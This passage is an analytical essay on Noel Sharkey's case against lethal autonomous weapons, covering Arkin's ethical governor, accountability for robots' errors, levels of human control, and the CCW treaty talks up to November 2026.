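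Sharkey compares Arkin's guilt variable to a thermostat. In his example, the owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating until the residents develop hypothermia, and a court makes him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who had it installed made the moral decision. The guilt variable works similarly, disabling the robot's weapons when a number reaches a set value. Arkin also says that a robot exhibits compassion if it strictly follows the laws of war. Sharkey replies that by this standard his refrigerator is compassionate because it has never kept food from his children.

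Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that their robot does not feel guilt as a human might. But they repeat the claim about compassion in the same paper, so Sharkey's complaint is fair. The complaint does not refute Arkin's practical claim, though. The thermostat keeps the residents alive without being ethical, and a weapon that reliably held its fire near hospitals would save lives whatever its designers called it. Whether such a weapon would be reliable is an engineering question.

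Some of Sharkey's engineering objections from 2012 are now dated. Image recognition has improved greatly since then. He also objected that the governor had no way to interpret the law in a particular context or to resolve conflicts between laws. AI language models can now process a mission's rules alongside an intelligence report and generate arguments for or against an attack. But nobody has an agreed set of right answers to test them against. Researchers could compare a model's answers with those of experienced commanders, but a high score would show only that its answers matched their subjective judgements. A model's reasoning is also harder to check than the governor's short list of rules.

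Arkin's later work addresses moral disagreement directly. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on how robots that deal with people could reconcile the conflicting answers of different ethical theories. A related abstract, *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* (2019), concedes that a morally competent robot appears "difficult or impossible" to create without an agreed moral theory. Arkin's governor was meant to avoid the need for such a theory by enforcing laws that states had already accepted. That approach does not work for proportionality, because the law leaves the moral question open.

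### Who answers for a robot's errors

Sharkey accepts that soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes, but notes that courts can hold them accountable. Nobody can punish a robot. Like a washing machine, it would not care about being switched off and would not work better under threat. The blame would therefore be spread among the many people behind it. Sharkey thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander who sent the robot if the fault was in its programming. Someone could also claim that the robot had been damaged or tampered with.

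*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives a fuller version of this argument. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, or the machine may have learned from experience in ways they could not predict. Blaming them, he argues, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander did not control the machine's choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, and then it would be a moral person, whose death in battle should trouble us as much as a soldier's. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, for whose deaths nobody answers, or to an officer who takes the blame for something he could not control.

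Sharkey cannot adopt all of Sparrow's argument. Sparrow's aircraft has beliefs and desires and might kill out of revenge, whereas Sharkey insists that robots are more like thermostats. If so, the people who program and launch a weapon are responsible for what it does, just as the care home's owner is responsible for the heating. Sparrow himself likens the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sharkey still faces the practical problem that a prosecutor may be unable to prove which of many people was at fault.

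Anderson and Waxman think critics attach too much importance to prosecutions. In a passage that Sharkey quotes, they write that trials are "just one of many mechanisms" for making armies obey the law. They warn that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey answers that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option", and that more civilians could die if nobody feared the consequences. His prediction is plausible where blame is so scattered that everyone expects to escape it, but weaker where an army names one officer who must answer for each launch. Arkin's governor similarly permits no attack until someone has assumed responsibility.

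Müller denies that a gap in responsibility is enough to condemn a technology. He argues that society accepts some deaths as nobody's fault when everyone involved has taken due care. People may die when an exceptional flood destroys a properly built bridge, for example, and patients sometimes die from the side effects of properly tested drugs. The comparison is imperfect because people who cross the bridge or take the drug also benefit from it. Civilians beneath an autonomous weapon benefit only if it kills fewer of them than the alternative would, and nobody has shown that it does.

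He also expects these weapons to make blame easier to trace, because they can record their orders and everything they do. This is a real advantage over a rifleman, whose account of a shooting may be the only one, but a much smaller advantage over a remotely controlled drone, which can keep the same records. A munition that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not already transmitted, which jamming may have prevented it from doing, and any records that survive belong to the army under suspicion.

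Müller would still rule out weapons that frequently killed people without anyone being responsible, and he wants binding technical standards for distinction and proportionality. Under his proposal, making or distributing a weapon that fell short of these standards would be a war crime, and a soldier who used a weapon outside its licensed conditions would be responsible for the result. Testers could write the standard for distinction as an error rate in a given setting, but for proportionality they would first have to agree how many civilian lives a military gain is worth.

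## From technical limits to a ban

Sharkey's technical objections alone show only that armies should keep autonomous weapons away from civilians until the weapons improve. But he wants states to stop developing these weapons and ban them permanently, a position he reached in stages.

### How the demand grew

In an early article that warned of a robot arms race, Sharkey asked for "international discussion and legislation about how, where and when" armies could use autonomous robots, but not for a ban. By 2009 he wanted states to restrict or ban deployment, at least until they had discussed tests. Of his two main publications of 2012, *Killing Made Easy* calls on states "at the very least" to discuss limits on the weapons' range and to pass laws that constrain them, while *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* calls for "a total global ban on the development of autonomous lethal targeting".

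These demands rested mainly on what robots could not do. In a later briefing, which refers to expert meetings held in 2014, Sharkey put first the moral argument that delegating the decision to kill to a machine "crosses a fundamental moral line". He quotes General Latiff, who called it "the ultimate human indignity". He also points to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that protects people by the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no treaty covers them. He had already quoted a similar view in *Killing Made Easy*, from Lee Fetterman, an American colonel who had used robots to search caves in Afghanistan and thought that "men should decide to kill other men, not machines".

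Better technology would weaken the technical argument for a ban but not the moral one. If a ban depends on error rates, it should end once machines make few enough errors. The moral argument is about whether a person has decided that someone should die, so it applies even to a machine that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. This also makes it hard to accept, because a state would have to reject the machine even if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

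The moral claim fits badly with Sharkey's comparison of robots to thermostats. If a robot is like a thermostat, it decides nothing, so a commander who launches one has arguably delegated no decision to it. Sharkey could answer that the lack of a human decision is what matters, but an artillery crew that shells a wood full of enemy troops has not decided on any particular soldier's death either, and few people think the crew has acted immorally. Sparrow concluded that the philosophical case for thinking these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a prohibition.

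### Why Sharkey does not rely on legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. In principle, these reviews could stop unlawful robots one at a time. Sharkey replies that the reviews may come too late, because a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it. Engineers could first develop an unarmed machine that drives itself, searches a town and locates people. Arming it would then be "a relatively simple add-on".

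His example is the Predator, which American military lawyers first approved for surveillance. After the air force armed it with Hellfire missiles in 2001, the Judge Advocate General's office said the combination needed no new review because the aircraft and the missile had each already passed one. The case is good evidence that a legal office may skip the most important review. But states could close this gap by agreeing that arming a robot, or adding software that selects targets, always creates a new weapon. The software rule would matter more today, since an update can make a piloted attack drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

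Such an agreement would not meet Sharkey's other objection to reviews. In his briefing he argues that nobody can formally verify the programs, or prove mathematically how they will behave. Reviewers have to rely on trials, and the weapon may still behave unpredictably in circumstances the trials did not cover. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, adds that it is unclear how anyone could guarantee the quality of reviews in both "hi-tech and lo-tech nations". Armies cannot formally verify soldiers either, but unlike a soldier's mistake, a programming error can recur in every weapon that runs the same program.

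Sharkey also expects states to abandon caution in wartime. If one state gains an advantage from autonomous weapons, a state that is losing will want them too. He points to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether a state may lawfully use them when its survival is at stake. He thinks governments could also cite survival to justify using autonomous weapons, and would do so long before they faced collapse. Without an explicit ban, he writes, military necessity may dictate their use "ready or not".

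The war in Ukraine supports this forecast, because jamming has given both armies a reason to let software steer drones onto their targets. But a government desperate enough to use an unreliable weapon may also break a treaty. Sharkey accepts this in a note to *Killing Made Easy*, writing that "any weapon that has been developed may be used" if a state's survival is in question. His ban therefore has to cover development. Even then, it would delay a desperate state only for as long as the weapon takes to build, which may not be long if the state already has drones and image-recognition software.

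### The lesson of the drones

In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*, Sharkey argues that drones show how security and intelligence agencies can misuse a new weapon to widen targeted killing. The CIA first fired a missile from a Predator in Yemen in 2002. Within a few years, Sharkey writes, it effectively had its own air force over Somalia, Yemen, Afghanistan and Pakistan. In October 2009 Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of extrajudicial killings, asked the United States for its legal justification, which it refused to give because the operations were covert. The State Department's legal adviser later said that American drone strikes complied with all applicable law, but outsiders had no way to check how the CIA chose its targets.

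In his lecture slides *ethical and IHL issues in military robotics*, Sharkey (2013) reported that the CIA had carried out 359 strikes in Pakistan since 2004, 307 of them under President Obama. He put the number killed at between 2,625 and 3,440 people, including 473 to 889 civilians.

These numbers show how far a state may go once it can attack without risking a crew. They do not show that autonomy would make matters worse, since a remotely controlled drone already removes that risk. Autonomy would remove one limit on the number of attacks, because each aircraft would no longer need a crew to control it. The example is also awkward for Sharkey because people controlled all of these strikes. If human control is supposed to prevent abuses, it matters what the person in control has to do.

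### Five levels of human control

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives a verdict on each of his five levels of human supervisory control.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
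| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

He draws his reasons from psychology, following Daniel Kahneman in separating fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation, which stress or haste easily disrupts. Automatic thinking is fine for riding a bicycle, but when people use it to judge targets, they suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. An observer may see people loading rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile to someone who has not noticed the wolf hunting his goats.

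At both level 2 and level 3, a program proposes targets and a person has the final say. Sharkey separates the levels because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. He cites an experiment by M.L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. But Sharkey admits that a ranked list at level 2 can have the same effect, because hurried operators tend to pick the target at the top. The time a person has to decide may therefore matter as much as the level.

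At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, which Sharkey thinks undermines the law's presumption in favour of protecting civilians. As an example of the errors caused by giving people little time to veto an attack, he cites the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war and killed three airmen.

This scale goes further than a ban on autonomous weapons. The Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender were working at level 3, which Sharkey rejects.

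Sharkey's conditions for proper control may be too strict. He says a commander should have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, be able to react to changes, and have a way to abort the attack quickly. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out ordinary artillery, since nobody can recall a shell. They would also rule out the Phalanx gun, since incoming missiles leave no time to deliberate, yet Sharkey accepts it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that a single level of control cannot suit every weapon and use. They would require a high level by default and allow only the exceptions that states agree on internationally. This would be a more orderly way to exempt the Phalanx than Sharkey's case-by-case judgements.

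The American government rejects the premise. Its 2018 paper for the CCW, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, explains that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The policy deliberately permits weapons whose programs make "decisions" about targeting. The paper also describes a safety system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. This is a good example of a machine that does better with less human control, but the system only has to avoid a crash and does not have to judge whom to kill.

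### Objections from those who want less than a ban

Anderson and Waxman argue against a ban because it could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey replies that they mention several leading roboticists working on distinction and proportionality but cite only Arkin. According to Sharkey, Arkin was researching neither and only suggested that machines would one day be capable of both. Sharkey calls such promises "hopeware". He would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on training and monitoring them better.

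This was a fair reply in 2012, but it does not justify a permanent ban, because it would fail if someone built such a machine. It better supports a moratorium. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, called for one on research, testing and production while states considered how to regulate the weapons. Sharkey cites Heyns approvingly, and his own early proposal, a ban until robots could obey the law, was much the same. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends on the moral claim, or on the fear that a moratorium would end as soon as a major power wanted the weapons.

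A narrower treaty could ban some offensive weapons and set special rules for defensive ones. Sharkey already accepts some defensive systems, but the two kinds are hard to separate. Mantis, the German defensive gun, might also fire back at a village.

John Canning, a US Navy engineer, suggested that armed forces "let men target men" and "let machines target other machines". Sharkey objected that a robot can seldom hit a weapon without also hitting the person using it, and may not be able to tell what is a weapon. He imagined a robot killing a little girl who points her ice cream at it. An enemy could also trick robots into killing civilians by putting weapons on the roof of a school or hospital. These are good objections to robots that hunt for rifles, but they do not apply to weapons that shoot down incoming shells, because shells have no people in them.

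### The campaign and the CCW

A year after Sharkey co-founded ICRAC, the committee issued a statement at an expert workshop in Berlin in September 2010. FindLaw's *When Machines Kill*, which appears to describe the same meeting, names him as one of the organisers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013. According to Sharkey, it grew into a coalition of 54 organisations from 26 countries, which called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* records that he also spoke for the campaign at an event on the CCW talks.

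By 2018 he was urging diplomats to discuss human control and spend less time on definitions. On 10 April he told the CCW's expert group, in a statement for ICRAC (2018), not to chase definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI". The next day, in another statement for ICRAC (2018), he pointed out that a weapon under meaningful human control is no longer autonomous. Focusing on human control lets states agree that a person must choose each target without first agreeing on what counts as artificial intelligence.

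As of July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 wanted some legally binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Sharkey was one campaigner among many, so these figures are weak evidence of his own influence. A state could also want a binding instrument without supporting his ban, since such an instrument could permit many of the weapons he wants to ban.

### Geneva, November 2026

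Political support for binding rules was strong before the CCW's review conference. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

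The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other states continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

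Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed, though his account is partisan because his publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer said the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

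The treaty's 128 parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The result falls short of the ban Sharkey wants. Even the drafts that Russia rejected left open which weapons states would prohibit, and any party can still veto a ban in 2028.

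### A treaty without the major powers

States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the CCW, so that Russia could not veto it. Sharkey favoured this approach in 2012, modelled on the campaigns that led to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. He reported that 133 states had signed the first and 107 had adopted the second. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, but he wrote that there had been "little substantial use" of the weapons since. He hoped that the treaties' rules would eventually become customary law, which can bind states that have not signed.

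The war in Ukraine has damaged this model. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions there on a large scale, Ukraine has used cluster munitions too, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Later that year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. Sharkey predicted decisions like these when he warned about military necessity, but the governments made them despite treaties like the one he recommends.

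The treaties have had some effect despite the withdrawals. Most members have stayed, and the mine ban led many of them to destroy their stocks. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members from buying them and put pressure on manufacturers in those countries. But it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count and destroy mines, while an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software.

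O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, thinks that even unsuccessful treaty negotiations could do much to create a customary ban. But customary law depends on what states do and what they accept as binding, and a state that consistently objects while a rule is forming can usually exempt itself from it. The United States told the CCW in 2018 that it deliberately permits weapons that make targeting decisions, which would help it claim such an exemption.
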